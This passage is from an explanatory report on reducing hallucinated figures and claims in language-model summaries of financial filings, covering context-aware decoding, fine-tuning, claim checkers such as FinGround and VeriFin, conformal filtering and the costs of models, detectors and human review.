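Ant's work also suggests how to avoid the damage that Li and Liu found. Before using reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that taught them to find the relevant passage among distractors, refuse when the evidence was missing, and correct unsupported statements. When an automatic check found that an answer did not match its source, they used the example to teach refusal instead. This raised Qwen3-14B's factuality score from 74.8 to 88.4. Li and Liu's calculation examples, by contrast, never showed the model when to leave a number out.

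### When memory and source disagree

A model that writes "13%" when the source in its prompt has "142%" is relying more on its training than on the source. Both affect the probability of the next token, and normally nothing in the program gives the source priority.

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues described in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2024), gives the source more weight without any further training. The program runs the model twice for each token, once with the source in the prompt and once without it. It then combines the two sets of scores:

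score(w) = (1 + α) · s(w | source, text so far) − α · s(w | text so far)

Here s is the model's raw score for token w, and α sets the strength of the correction. Converted to probabilities, this means that a token's new probability is proportional to:

p_with · (p_with / p_without)^α

Tokens that the source makes more likely get a boost. Words such as "the", which are about equally likely either way, get none.

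Suppose a fine-tuned model is about to state Tarnbrook's revenue, and the candidates are the correct $412.0 million and a memorised $3.3 billion. With the release in the prompt, the model gives them probabilities of 40% and 60%, so ordinary decoding would favour the memorised figure. Without the release, the probabilities are 2% and 98%. Setting α to 0.5 raises the probability of the correct figure from 40% to 79%, and setting α to 1 raises it to 96%.

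The method can't correct a misreading of the source. Suppose the model is choosing a figure for Medical revenue and gives a probability of 55% to the Industrial segment's $268.0 million and 45% to the correct $144.0 million. Without the release, it would give both figures about the same low probability. With α at 1, the wrong figure's probability rises to 60%, because the method strengthens whichever reading already has the higher probability. The method also makes the model more likely to repeat a misprint in the filing.

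Lakara and colleagues cite Shi's work as evidence that contrasting predictions reduces hallucination when a model writes from a supplied text. Li and Liu suggest, but have not yet tested, a variant for memorised figures. Both runs include the source, but the second uses a different instruction, such as asking for a summary that emphasises specific figures. The program then subtracts a multiple of the second run's scores from the first's. This should suppress memorised amounts when the source contains no amounts. If the source does contain amounts, the second instruction would presumably make those more likely too, so subtracting its scores could suppress correct figures.

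A simpler idea, also untested in their study, is to stop the model from generating currency amounts when the source has none. In principle, this would have prevented the invented amounts in all 116 of the prose-trained model's bad summaries of such texts. It would not help with an ordinary earnings release, which contains many amounts.

All these methods need access to the model's token probabilities and control over which token it writes next. A bank has both if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers. Commercial services usually return finished text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which isn't enough for context-aware decoding. Context-aware decoding also needs a second run of the model without the filing, which adds computation for every token, although the prompt for that run is much shorter.

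### When to train and when to switch models

Switching to a better model usually reduces errors more than training the current one. In Yin and colleagues' tests on stocks, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 80.0 to 83.6, but Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size, scored 86.5 without training. On the mixed questions, the untrained Qwen model led the trained Llama model by eight points. In Lakara and colleagues' tests, moving up one model size always helped more than training. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat the trained 0.5-billion-parameter one by four points, and the untrained 3-billion-parameter model beat the trained 1.5-billion-parameter one by five.

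Training makes more sense when a firm can't switch to a better model. Lakara and colleagues point out that regulation or security requirements can rule out models that run on another company's servers, and limited hardware may rule out larger ones. A firm may also be using the best model it is allowed to run already. Ant Group started from a capable model with 32 billion parameters and still reduced its measured errors, but it used 96 specialised processors for each of its two training stages. Yin and colleagues used eight for their smaller models.

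A firm that trains a model should reward supported claims and include examples where the right response is to leave a figure out. Improving the style is a poor reason to take the risk of training on financial prose, since instructions in the prompt can change the style too. The final test should use a detector not used in training and human checks of a sample of summaries. It should also include filings with some figures removed, because Li and Liu's models did worst on those.

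The benefit of fine-tuning may not last long, because a fine-tuned model is still based on the version it started from, and a newer version can be much more faithful. It is therefore worth testing the latest off-the-shelf models on the same filings before each new round of fine-tuning.

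## Checking and repairing a summary after it is written

A firm can also leave the model unchanged and check its output. This works with any model, including commercial ones that return only finished text. Two systems from 2026, FinGround and VeriFin, do this for financial claims. FinGround tries to judge every claim and rewrite those that fail, while VeriFin judges only figures it can trace to tagged data. Both were built to check answers to questions, so their results are only indirect evidence about summaries.

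### How FinGround checks a claim

FinGround retrieves passages and tables, and a model answers the question from them. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model then splits the answer into atomic claims and sorts them into six types, because a date and a profit margin need different checks. The shares below come from 4,847 claims in the answers Guo and colleagues used to test the detector.

| Type | Share of claims | Example | Check |
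|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 31.2% | Medical revenue was $268.0 million | Match the figure to a table cell |
| Temporal | 18.7% | The quarter ended on June 30 | Extract the date and compare it |
| Comparative | 16.8% | Revenue grew 6% | Recalculate the change |
| Entity and attribute | 14.3% | The finance chief is a former auditor | Match the name to the role |
| Computational | 13.8% | Operating margin was 13.8% | Rebuild the formula and recalculate |
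| Regulatory | 5.2% | The company complied with a named SEC rule | Look up the rule |

To check Tarnbrook's operating margin, FinGround would look for the formula among its 47 templates, take operating income and revenue from the release, and calculate 13.0%. The summary's 13.8% is about 6% too high, outside the 0.5% tolerance, so FinGround would mark the claim as contradicted. The invented recovery in hospital demand doesn't fit any of the six types well, but FinGround should still find no evidence for it and mark it as unverifiable. FinGround then rewrites contradicted and unverifiable claims, citing a paragraph or table cell for each new version.

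### What FinGround achieved

Guo and colleagues compared FinGround with GPT-4o, which reasoned step by step but had no checker. They tested both on FinQA, FinanceBench and TAT-QA, which is a set of questions about financial tables and text. The table shows the share of hallucinated claims for GPT-4o, the full FinGround, and versions of FinGround with one part removed.

| System | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench | Overall accuracy |
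|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.6% | 15.2% | 22.4% | 71.9% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 71.2% |
| Without claim types | 7.2% | 8.1% | 11.7% | 70.5% |
| Without table retrieval | 5.9% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 66.2% |
| Without rewriting | 3.6% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 63.8% |

About half of the improvement on FinQA came from better retrieval. When GPT-4o received the same passages and tables as FinGround, its hallucination rate fell from 18.6% to 11.3%. Checking and rewriting accounted for the rest of the drop, to 3.6%.

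FinGround roughly halved its hallucination rate by sorting claims by type. Rewriting bad claims gave the same hallucination rates as deleting them, but it preserved more correct answers, which made accuracy 7.4 points higher.

Hallucinations fell by about four fifths, but overall accuracy barely changed, going from 71.9% to 71.2% in the published figures. A simple average of FinGround's accuracy on the three benchmarks is 73.8%, which would be a gain of about two points. The paper doesn't explain why this average differs from the published 71.2%.

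The FinQA results suggest why the gain was so small. Better retrieval alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 75.8%, while the full system scored 75.1%. A checker can detect an unsupported claim without being able to supply the right answer. It can also pass a claim that is true but doesn't answer the question, such as the revenue of the wrong segment.

The best current models make fewer errors than GPT-4o, so a checker like this would probably lower their hallucination rates by fewer percentage points. It would also miss some subtler errors. On 50 claims with figures within 5% of the right value, FinGround caught only 71.4% of the errors.

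FinGround is cheap to run. With the small detector, a query cost $0.003, and 95% of queries finished within 3.8 seconds. Using GPT-4o as the detector raised the cost to $0.047 and the time to 8.2 seconds, but lowered the hallucination rate on FinQA from 3.6% to 2.9%. GPT-4o removed about one more bad claim in every 140 for an extra 4.4 cents per query, which seems a good price for a summary that clients will read.

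### Repairs that add errors

A rewritten claim can be wrong too. When Guo and colleagues evaluated 300 of FinGround's rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful and 4.1% contained a new error. In one example, an answer gave the improvement in operating margin as 3.2 percentage points. FinGround changed this to 1.2, but the right figure was 1.1.

Repairs can introduce new errors, and the risk grows when an answer needs several. The share of answers with a new error was 4.1% after one repair, 7.9% after two and 14.3% after three or more. Rewriting the whole answer reduced the last figure to 8.6%, but that comparison covers only about 30 answers, so the improvement could be due to chance. Repair without separate checks for each type of claim did much worse, introducing new hallucinations in 34% of the calculated figures it rewrote.

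A firm should check every rewritten claim again. If a figure fails the check twice, deleting it is safer than rewriting it again, provided the reader can see that something is missing. FinGround has a setting that removes bad claims instead of rewriting them. Guo and colleagues recommend this setting for high-stakes regulatory work.

In a four-week trial, 24 analysts at one financial firm used FinGround on 1,847 questions about 43 filings. They found 27 hallucinations that it had missed, 56% of which involved calculated figures whose inputs were not in the retrieved text. The reported false-positive rate was 6.1%. Twenty of the analysts rated FinGround at least 4 out of 5 for practical use. They most valued messages that showed a conflict directly, such as a source figure of $4.2 billion next to the answer's $4.8 billion.

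The pilot had no control group. The analysts could report only the misses they noticed, so the true number was probably higher, especially if some came to trust the system and checked less carefully.

### How VeriFin checks a figure

*VeriFin* checks a proposed answer to a question by working out the answer independently. A language model first identifies the metric, period and unit the question concerns, and the figures and formula needed to answer it. A program then looks up the figures in the company's XBRL data. The program accepts a formula only if it comes from the question, the filing's calculation relationships, a registry of standard definitions, or a definition in the filing's text.

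Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 show how this works. If x₁ is research and development and x₂ is selling, general and administrative costs, the conditions are:

x₁ = 34,550

x₂ = 27,601

v = x₁ + x₂ = 62,151

|v − answer| ≤ 0.5

All amounts are in millions of dollars. The tolerance is 0.5 because the filing reports to the nearest million. An answer of 62,151 meets every condition, so VeriFin returns "verified".

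Suppose the model instead took the total for fiscal 2024, $57,467 million, from the next column. That is a real Apple figure with the right label, so a search of the filing would find it. But it differs from the calculated total by $4,684 million, so VeriFin returns "violated". If the program can't find an accepted formula or either of the two inputs for fiscal 2025, it abstains.

The final decision comes from a solver, a program that tests whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Ordinary arithmetic would be enough for a simple sum like this one, but a solver can also list the conditions that conflict, which helps a reviewer find the error.

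VeriFin's tolerance is also better suited to financial figures than FinGround's. FinGround's half-percent tolerance is about $311 million for Apple's operating expenses, so it could accept a total that was wrong by $300 million. For small numbers, half a percent can be too strict. The margin improvement in FinGround's failed repair was 1.14 points before rounding, so even the correctly rounded 1.1 is off by more than 3%. VeriFin allows 0.05 for a percentage with one decimal place, so it would accept 1.1 and reject 1.2.

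### VeriFin against a model judge

The researchers tested VeriFin on 600 questions they built from the filings of 28 US companies. They also used selected numerical questions from FinanceBench and from TAT-DQA, a related set of questions about whole financial documents. They compared VeriFin with a language model that judged the same answers from retrieved evidence. The number of correct answers the judge rejected, and most of its other counts for GPT-5.5, can be calculated from the published percentages.

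| Answers checked | Checker | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 600 questions from filings | VeriFin | 304 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| | Judge | 166 | 87 | About 202 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, the same 600 questions | VeriFin | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| | Judge | About 554 | 1 | About 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, 403 questions from TAT-DQA | VeriFin | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |
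| | Judge | About 370 | 31 | Almost none | 0 |

For Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 83% more correct answers than the judge and no wrong ones. On TAT-DQA, the judge accepted almost all of GPT-5.5's answers, including 31 wrong ones. VeriFin accepted none of those 31, but it gave no verdict on a fifth of the answers.

VeriFin's advantage on the 600 questions nearly disappeared when GPT-5.5 supplied the answers, because only three of its answers were wrong. VeriFin rejected all three, but it also rejected 37 correct answers, so more than nine in ten of its 40 rejections were false alarms.

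VeriFin accepted no wrong answers from any of six answer models on any of the three test sets. This result is strong for the larger sets but much weaker where VeriFin accepted few answers. For example, it accepted only ten of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on FinanceBench, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted answers that are correct runs from 69.2% to 100%.

The tests also suited VeriFin, because the researchers built the 600 questions from the same kind of calculation relationships that it uses to check answers, and 19 of the 59 metrics in its registry were specific to FinanceBench. VeriFin would probably abstain more often on a bank's own questions.

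The language model that plans the check is a weak point because it can misread the question. In one case, VeriFin compared an answer for fiscal 2025 with figures for fiscal 2026. In another, it confused the value of property and equipment before depreciation with the value after. Both mistakes led it to reject correct answers, but a misread question could in principle also lead it to accept a wrong one.

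VeriFin's explanations may help a model correct itself. When simply asked to try again, Qwen3-30B corrected 6.5% of its rejected wrong answers on the 600-question set. When given details of the conflict, it corrected 46.3% on the first attempt. The two figures come from different subsets of answers, so the comparison is only suggestive. All of these answers were known to be wrong, but in practice a bank would also be asking the model to "correct" some right ones. With a model as accurate as GPT-5.5, it would be better to send rejected answers to a person.

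The gaps in XBRL limit VeriFin too, so it can't check many of the numbers in management's discussion. It also doesn't try to check qualitative claims. To check a summary, a program would first have to turn each figure into a question, such as "What was Tarnbrook's operating margin in the second quarter of fiscal 2026?", and that step could introduce errors. Companies also often publish an earnings release before the tagged filing, so the data needed to check a summary of the release may not be available yet.

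### Small checkers trained on planted errors

Smaller models can learn to check financial text by training on planted errors. In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) had a model insert labelled errors, such as a wrong date or an unsupported sentence, into answers about financial reports. They then trained small models to find and correct the errors. The table compares the small models' results with those of two OpenAI models. Three other models scored the corrected text out of 100 for agreement with the source.

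| Model | Finding errors (F1) | Scored by GPT-4 Turbo | Scored by o3-mini | Scored by Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 77.8% | 40.1 | 41.1 | 41.8 |
| o3 | 90.3% | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, trained | 88.3% | 78.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Phi-4, trained | 97.5% | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |

Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, found more of the errors than o3 but was usually worse at correcting them. Its lead in detection may not carry over to the natural errors in real summaries, because the test errors came from the same process as the training errors. It might make sense to use a small model to find errors and a stronger one to correct them.

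In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) kept the claim and altered the document instead. Their program might change a figure in the source, assign it to another year, or delete the evidence. They used 14,304 examples to train MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter detector, to answer "yes" if the document supports a claim and "no" if it doesn't.

Training raised its F1 from 67.3% to 86.4%, compared with 90.4% for GPT-4o. But F1 does not capture a difference that matters when choosing a checker. The rates in the next table are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which treat "supported" as the positive result.

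| Checker | Test | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, before training | FISCAL's own | 14.8% | 41.8% |
| MiniCheck, after training | FISCAL's own | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | FISCAL's own | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| MiniCheck, after training | FinDVer | 7.2% | 41.6% |
| MiniCheck, after training | Fin-Fact | About 12% | 52.6% |

On FISCAL's own test, the trained checker accepted fewer unsupported claims than GPT-4o, although its F1 was lower. On the other two tests, it rejected about half of the supported claims. If it rejected supported claims at the same rate as on FinDVer, it would wrongly flag about eight claims in a faultless 20-claim summary.

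The length of FinDVer's claims may be part of the problem. For *FINDVER* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2024), financial experts wrote true and false claims about annual and quarterly reports. The claims average 46 words in the part of the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues used to compare their checker with other models, but the checker was trained on single-fact claims. Splitting long claims before checking them might therefore reduce the false alarms. The task is also hard for larger models. GPT-4o judged 76.2% of FinDVer's claims correctly, compared with 93.3% for human experts.

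### Filtering with a statistical guarantee

Unlike these checkers, conformal filtering can guarantee a particular error rate on new summaries, under certain conditions. It uses summaries that people have already checked to decide how strict a detector should be. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method for text from language models.

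Suppose a bank has 19 old summaries in which people have marked every claim as supported or unsupported. A detector scores each claim, with higher scores meaning more support. For each summary, the bank finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed all the unsupported claims. It then takes the second-highest of the 19 cut-offs and deletes every claim in new summaries that scores below it.

A new summary also has a lowest safe cut-off, which nobody knows. If the new summary comes from the same mix as the old ones, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 20 possible places in the order. In 18 of those places, the bank's chosen cut-off is high enough. The chance that every remaining claim is supported is therefore at least 18/20, or 90%. In general, with n labelled summaries and an accepted failure rate of α, the bank uses the cut-off in this position:

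⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee is:

P(every remaining claim is supported) ≥ 1 − α

With only 19 labelled summaries, the strictest possible target is 95%. A target of 99% needs at least 99.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new summaries could be shuffled together without changing the statistics. A new model version, a different prompt or a new type of filing can violate this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the cut-off using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to text by Qwen3-4B. The share of outputs with no false claims could then fall below the target, and the shortfall was largest on mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones.

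The guarantee also holds only on average across all summaries. A bank could reach 95% overall while doing much worse on insurers than on retailers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) describes a version with a separate guarantee for each group, but each group then needs enough labelled examples of its own.

### How much text is lost

The method reaches its target by deleting text, often a lot of it. In Mohri and Hashimoto's test on biographies written by GPT-4, the share with no false claims rose from about 25% to about 80%, but the filter removed roughly half of the claims.

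In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) found even larger losses at stricter targets. They filtered answers to 60 general-knowledge questions from each of three sets. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on two of those sets.

| Question set | Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Of those, fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
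| TriviaQA | 80% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 60.3% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 31.1% | 48.4% | 95.1% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 44.7% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 19.7% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 71.7% |

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no unsupported claim. On Natural Questions, the filter met its 95% target mostly by returning empty answers. Non-empty answers were fully supported only about 72% of the time. A bank that uses this method should therefore also report how many summaries were empty and how reliable the others were.

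A better detector would let the filter keep more text. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how similar their embeddings were to those of the retrieved documents. This would be a poor choice for finance, because changing a figure often barely changes the embedding. Chen and colleagues found that small entailment classifiers worked at least as well as prompting a language model for its confidence, and used far less computation.

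Deleting claims can also leave awkward prose. Asking a language model to smooth it out brings back the risk of invented claims, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out. The guarantee covers the claims that remain after filtering, not a model's rewrite of them, so a bank may prefer to present those claims as a list.

### Causes, outlook and emphasis

Claims about causes are harder to check than figures. A checker can reject the claim about Tarnbrook's hospital recovery because the release never mentions hospitals. But suppose the release had said, in separate paragraphs, that revenue grew and that hospitals placed more orders. A summary that joined the two with "because" would add a claim the company never made, even though the release supports each half. The detector that Chen, Zhu and Wang tested missed unsupported inferences like this far more often than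 wrong numbers.

A summary can get a forecast's figure, metric and period right but overstate its certainty, for example by saying revenue "will reach" $420 million next quarter when the company only expects it to. Checkers can also wrongly flag cautious language. Over half of FinGround's false alarms involved hedged wording, such as "may" or "could potentially" in risk disclosures.

Checking claims one at a time cannot detect misleading emphasis. A summary could open with record revenue and mention a breached loan agreement only in the last line, and every claim in it would still be supported. For now, a person has to judge whether the summary gives each fact appropriate weight.

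### Important facts left out

Omissions are easier to control than emphasis if people can agree on what must be included. In *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the conformal method to keep important sentences instead of removing false ones. One of their tests used earnings-call transcripts in which experts had marked about 10% of the sentences as important. A model scored every sentence for importance, and the researchers used 100 labelled transcripts to set the cut-off for keeping a sentence.

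The aim was to keep at least 80% of the important sentences in at least 80% of summaries. Even the best scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could remove only 37% of the text while meeting this target, whereas a perfect scorer could have removed around 90%. The average transcript had about 46 sentences, so its summary would still have about 29.

Asking GPT-4o mini to keep the important information gave much shorter summaries, but only 55% to 70% of them kept the required share. Letting it rewrite the sentences that the conformal method had selected worked much better, and the results were just as short. Rewriting brings back the risk of hallucination, so the rewritten text would still need a faithfulness check. The guarantee also no longer applies to it.

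The labels also depend on the reader. A lender might mark every sentence about debt, while a shareholder might care more about growth, so a bank that serves both would need a separate set of labelled transcripts for each.

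## What lower error rates cost in computing and human review

Summarising a 50,000-token filing can cost less than a cent or more than a dollar, depending on the model and how much it reasons. Half an hour of an analyst's time costs far more, so a better model or detector can pay for itself by reducing how much people have to check, even without counting the errors it prevents.

### The cost of one summary

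The expected cost of a summary has four parts:

cost = G + K + r·V + m·L

G is the cost of generating the summary, K is the cost of checking it automatically, and V is the cost of having a person review it. The check flags the summary with probability r. An error reaches the reader with probability m, and L is the loss it causes.

A firm can look up G and K, and it can estimate r, m and V from a trial on its own documents. L is much harder to estimate because it depends on who reads the summary and what they do with it. A wrong figure in an internal note may waste a few minutes, while the same figure in a client's investment memo could lead to a bad trade or a complaint.

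L also varies between errors in the same kind of summary. The clinicians who checked notes for Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of hallucinations as major, but there seems to be no similar grading for financial summaries. If 44% of a bank's errors were also major, and a major error cost $1,000 and a minor one $5, the average loss would be about $443. Minor errors would contribute less than $3 of that, so the bank mainly needs a good estimate of how common and costly its major errors are.

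### What the models cost to run

Developers charge per million tokens, with separate prices for input and output. They bill reasoning as output, even if the user never sees it. The table shows the cost of turning a 50,000-token filing into a 1,000-token summary (about 750 words) with three amounts of reasoning. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, the GPT-6.2 Astra price from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the Gemini prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model, comes from another OpenAI price list.

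| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | No reasoning | 4,000 reasoning tokens | 20,000 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.55¢ | 0.75¢ | 1.55¢ |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.55¢ | 0.75¢ | 1.55¢ |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | 1.75¢ | 2.75¢ | 6.75¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 22¢ | 30¢ | 62¢ |
| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4 / $20 | 22¢ | 30¢ | 62¢ |
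| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 44¢ | 60¢ | $1.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | 44¢ | 60¢ | $1.24 |

With 4,000 reasoning tokens, Fable costs 80 times as much as Haiku. Large models from different developers differ in cost by only a factor of two.

These prices change often. Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon cost half as much until a promotion ended at the end of November 2026. Fable's price has fallen, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the previous version's price as $10 for input and $50 for output. Each developer's model can also split the same filing into a different number of tokens, so a firm should compare actual bills as well as list prices.

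Reading the filing accounts for 91% of Fable's cost without reasoning and 32% with 20,000 reasoning tokens. A lower-priced model can therefore cost as much as a higher-priced one if it reasons for longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10, would cost 31 cents with 20,000 reasoning tokens, slightly more than Opus with 4,000. Jackson and colleagues include reasoning tokens in their cost comparisons because models given equally long inputs used very different numbers of tokens.

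Several pricing rules matter for long filings:

- Haiku's prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. A 110,000-token annual report would cost 6.75 cents with 5,000 tokens of output, but only 1.6 cents as two halves with 5,000 tokens of output each. Splitting the report can introduce errors of its own, however.
- Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer. This suits a bank that summarises filings overnight but not one that needs an earnings release summarised within minutes.
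- Keeping the data in a particular region adds 10% for the current models of all three developers.
- A developer can store a processed filing for reuse, which is called prompt caching. Storing a 50,000-token filing for Fable costs 50 cents instead of the usual 40, but each later request reads it for 1 cent.

Caching makes it cheaper for a model to read the same filing a second time. If Fable writes a summary and then checks it, producing 5,000 tokens of output each time, two separate requests would cost about $1.20, and caching would lower the total to about 91 cents. But a model that checks its own work may misread the same table twice. A different model would be more independent, but it can't use the cached copy. Haiku could do the check for less than a cent, although nobody seems to have measured how many of Fable's errors it would catch.

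### Does a higher price buy faithfulness?

No published test seems to have given all the models in the table the same filings to summarise, so nobody can say how many hallucinations the extra 59 cents for Fable would prevent. The evidence from older models is mixed.

Paying more for a model is easiest to justify when summaries include calculated figures. In FAITH, the leading commercial models restored most figures that required a comparison or a ratio, while much smaller open models failed on most of them. Larger models also beat smaller ones from the same developer on FACTS Grounding, where GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by 11 points. A large model is therefore more likely to benefit a firm that includes margins and growth rates in its summaries or asks varied questions about a filing, but doing the arithmetic in code should reduce the advantage.

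Cheaper models may be more faithful for plain summaries. In Vectara's rankings, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hallucinated in just over 3% of summaries, compared with more than 10% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Even if Vectara's hallucination detector exaggerates this gap, a firm that only needs short summaries repeating what a document says has no reason, based on these results, to pay for the larger models.

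Price is also a poor guide to whether a model will decline a question it can't answer correctly. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 had more than four times the hallucination rate of Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same list price. GPT-6.2 Astra costs twice as much as either and had the highest rate of the three.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, an older small model, also did well on this measure. Jackson and colleagues found that it answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, answered 39% correctly but gave wrong answers to about 49%. The researchers suggest that models like Haiku may suit systems in which the model can look up information. However, the test measures memory, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

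### When a better model pays for itself

Suppose one model costs 5 cents per summary and hallucinates in 3% of summaries, while another costs 0.2 cents and hallucinates in 5%. Nobody checks the results. The better model costs 4.8 cents more and prevents errors in 2% of summaries, so the loss at which the two cost the same is:

L = (0.05 − 0.002) / (0.05 − 0.03) = $2.40

The better model is worth its price if a missed error costs more than $2.40 on average. That is less than three minutes of work for an analyst who costs $60 an hour. Almost any error that someone later has to find and correct would cost more.

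The break-even loss rises quickly if the better model is expensive or only slightly more faithful. Moving from Haiku to Fable, with 4,000 reasoning tokens, adds about 59 cents per summary:

| Reduction in summaries with an error | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | $11.85 |
| 2 points | $29.63 |
| 0.5 points | $118.50 |
| None, or an increase | Never worth it on these grounds |

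If an error costs $100, Fable would have to prevent an error in about 0.6% of summaries to justify its price. With error rates around 3%, a firm would need roughly 6,200 summaries from each model to show that a 0.6 percentage point difference was unlikely to be due to chance, even with perfect checking.

When errors are expensive, the price of the model hardly matters. If an error costs $10,000, preventing one error in every 17,000 summaries would cover the extra cost of Fable. Such a firm should use whichever model makes the fewest errors on its own documents, which may not be the most expensive one.

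### Adding a detector

Suppose the firm keeps the cheaper model and adds a detector that catches 90% of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If 5% of summaries contain errors, a person reviews 9.25% of all summaries, and 0.5% reach the reader with an error the detector missed.

Errors fall by nine tenths, but more than half of the flags are false. If each review takes ten minutes and costs $10, the firm spends an average of 92.5 cents per summary on review, far more than it spends on the model. The detector's price also matters little, since FinGround's checks cost only $0.003 per query with a small detector and $0.047 with GPT-4o.

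The next table compares five approaches at three levels of loss. It uses the 0.2-cent and 5-cent models from the earlier example and a detector that costs 0.3 cents. Reviewers cost $10 per summary, and we assume for now that they correct every error they are shown.

| Approach | Summaries with an error that reaches the reader | Cost if an error loses $10 | $100 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model alone | 5% | $0.50 | $5.00 | $500.00 |
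| Better model alone | 3% | $0.35 | $3.05 | $300.05 |
| Cheaper model with detector | 0.5% | $0.98 | $1.43 | $50.93 |
| Better model with detector | 0.3% | $0.84 | $1.11 | $30.81 |
| Cheaper model, person reviews everything | 0% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

If an error costs only $10, checking isn't worthwhile. With the better model, the detector pays for itself when an error costs more than about $28. Having a person review everything is cheapest only when an error costs more than about $3,100.

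With a detector in place, the better model is cheaper overall, however much the firm loses when an error reaches the reader. It produces fewer bad summaries, so the detector sends 7.55% of all summaries to review instead of 9.25%. That saves 17 cents per summary in review, over three times the extra 4.8 cents for the model. A firm that reviews flagged summaries may therefore save money by using a more faithful model, even if errors that reach the reader cost it nothing.

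Reducing false flags has a similar effect. If the detector wrongly flagged 2.5% of good summaries instead of 5%, only 6.9% of the cheaper model's summaries would go to review. The firm would save about 24 cents per summary, so it could pay up to that much extra per summary for the better detector.

A firm can also shorten each review. If the detector marks the doubtful claim and shows the relevant table cell next to it, the reviewer may need only a minute or two. But checking a single claim won't reveal other errors that the detector missed, so the firm should still have people read some summaries in full.

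### Passing only the hard cases to a larger model

A firm can use a cascade of models before it involves a person. A small model summarises every document, a check flags any summary that isn't good enough, and a larger model redoes only the flagged ones.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested cascades in *FrugalGPT*. They trained a small model to score the reliability of each answer, and a low score sent the question to the next, more expensive model. In one test, the models had to work out from financial news headlines whether the price of gold was rising or falling. The cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at 98% lower cost. With a budget of about a fifth of GPT-4's cost, it was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4, because the smaller models correctly answered some questions GPT-4 got wrong.

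Classifying a headline is much easier than summarising a filing, so a small model can handle more of the work. On questions about short passages of text, the saving was 59%. *AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result, cutting computing costs by more than half for about the same performance. A smaller model answered a question about a document, then checked several times whether the document supported its answer. A separate program used the results of those checks to decide whether to call the larger model.

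Both studies used models that are now old, and neither measured hallucinations in summaries of filings. But the formula shows how much a cascade could save at current prices. Suppose Haiku writes every summary for 0.75 cents and makes errors in 5% of them, and the same detector sends 9.25% to Fable at 60 cents each. The average cost would be about 6.6 cents per summary, compared with 60 cents for using Fable every time.

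The number of errors that remain depends on whether the two models fail on the same documents. If Fable makes errors in 3% of summaries, and its failures are independent of Haiku's, it would get about 3% of the flagged documents wrong. That would add 0.28 percentage points to the 0.5% that the detector missed, for a total of about 0.8%, much lower than Fable's rate on its own.

But documents that are hard for one model are often hard for others. If Fable failed on half of the documents that Haiku got wrong, the cascade would leave errors in about 2.75% of summaries, only slightly fewer than Fable alone. In FAITH's shopping-centre example, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both ignored the mortgage and gave the same wrong price. A larger model could likewise repeat a smaller one's mistake.

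A firm should therefore run the detector again on the larger model's summary and send anything that fails twice to a person. It should also measure the whole cascade, because how often the two models and the detector fail together can't be worked out from their separate error rates. False flags are less of a problem when they go to the larger model than when they go to a person, since each one costs 60 cents instead of $10.

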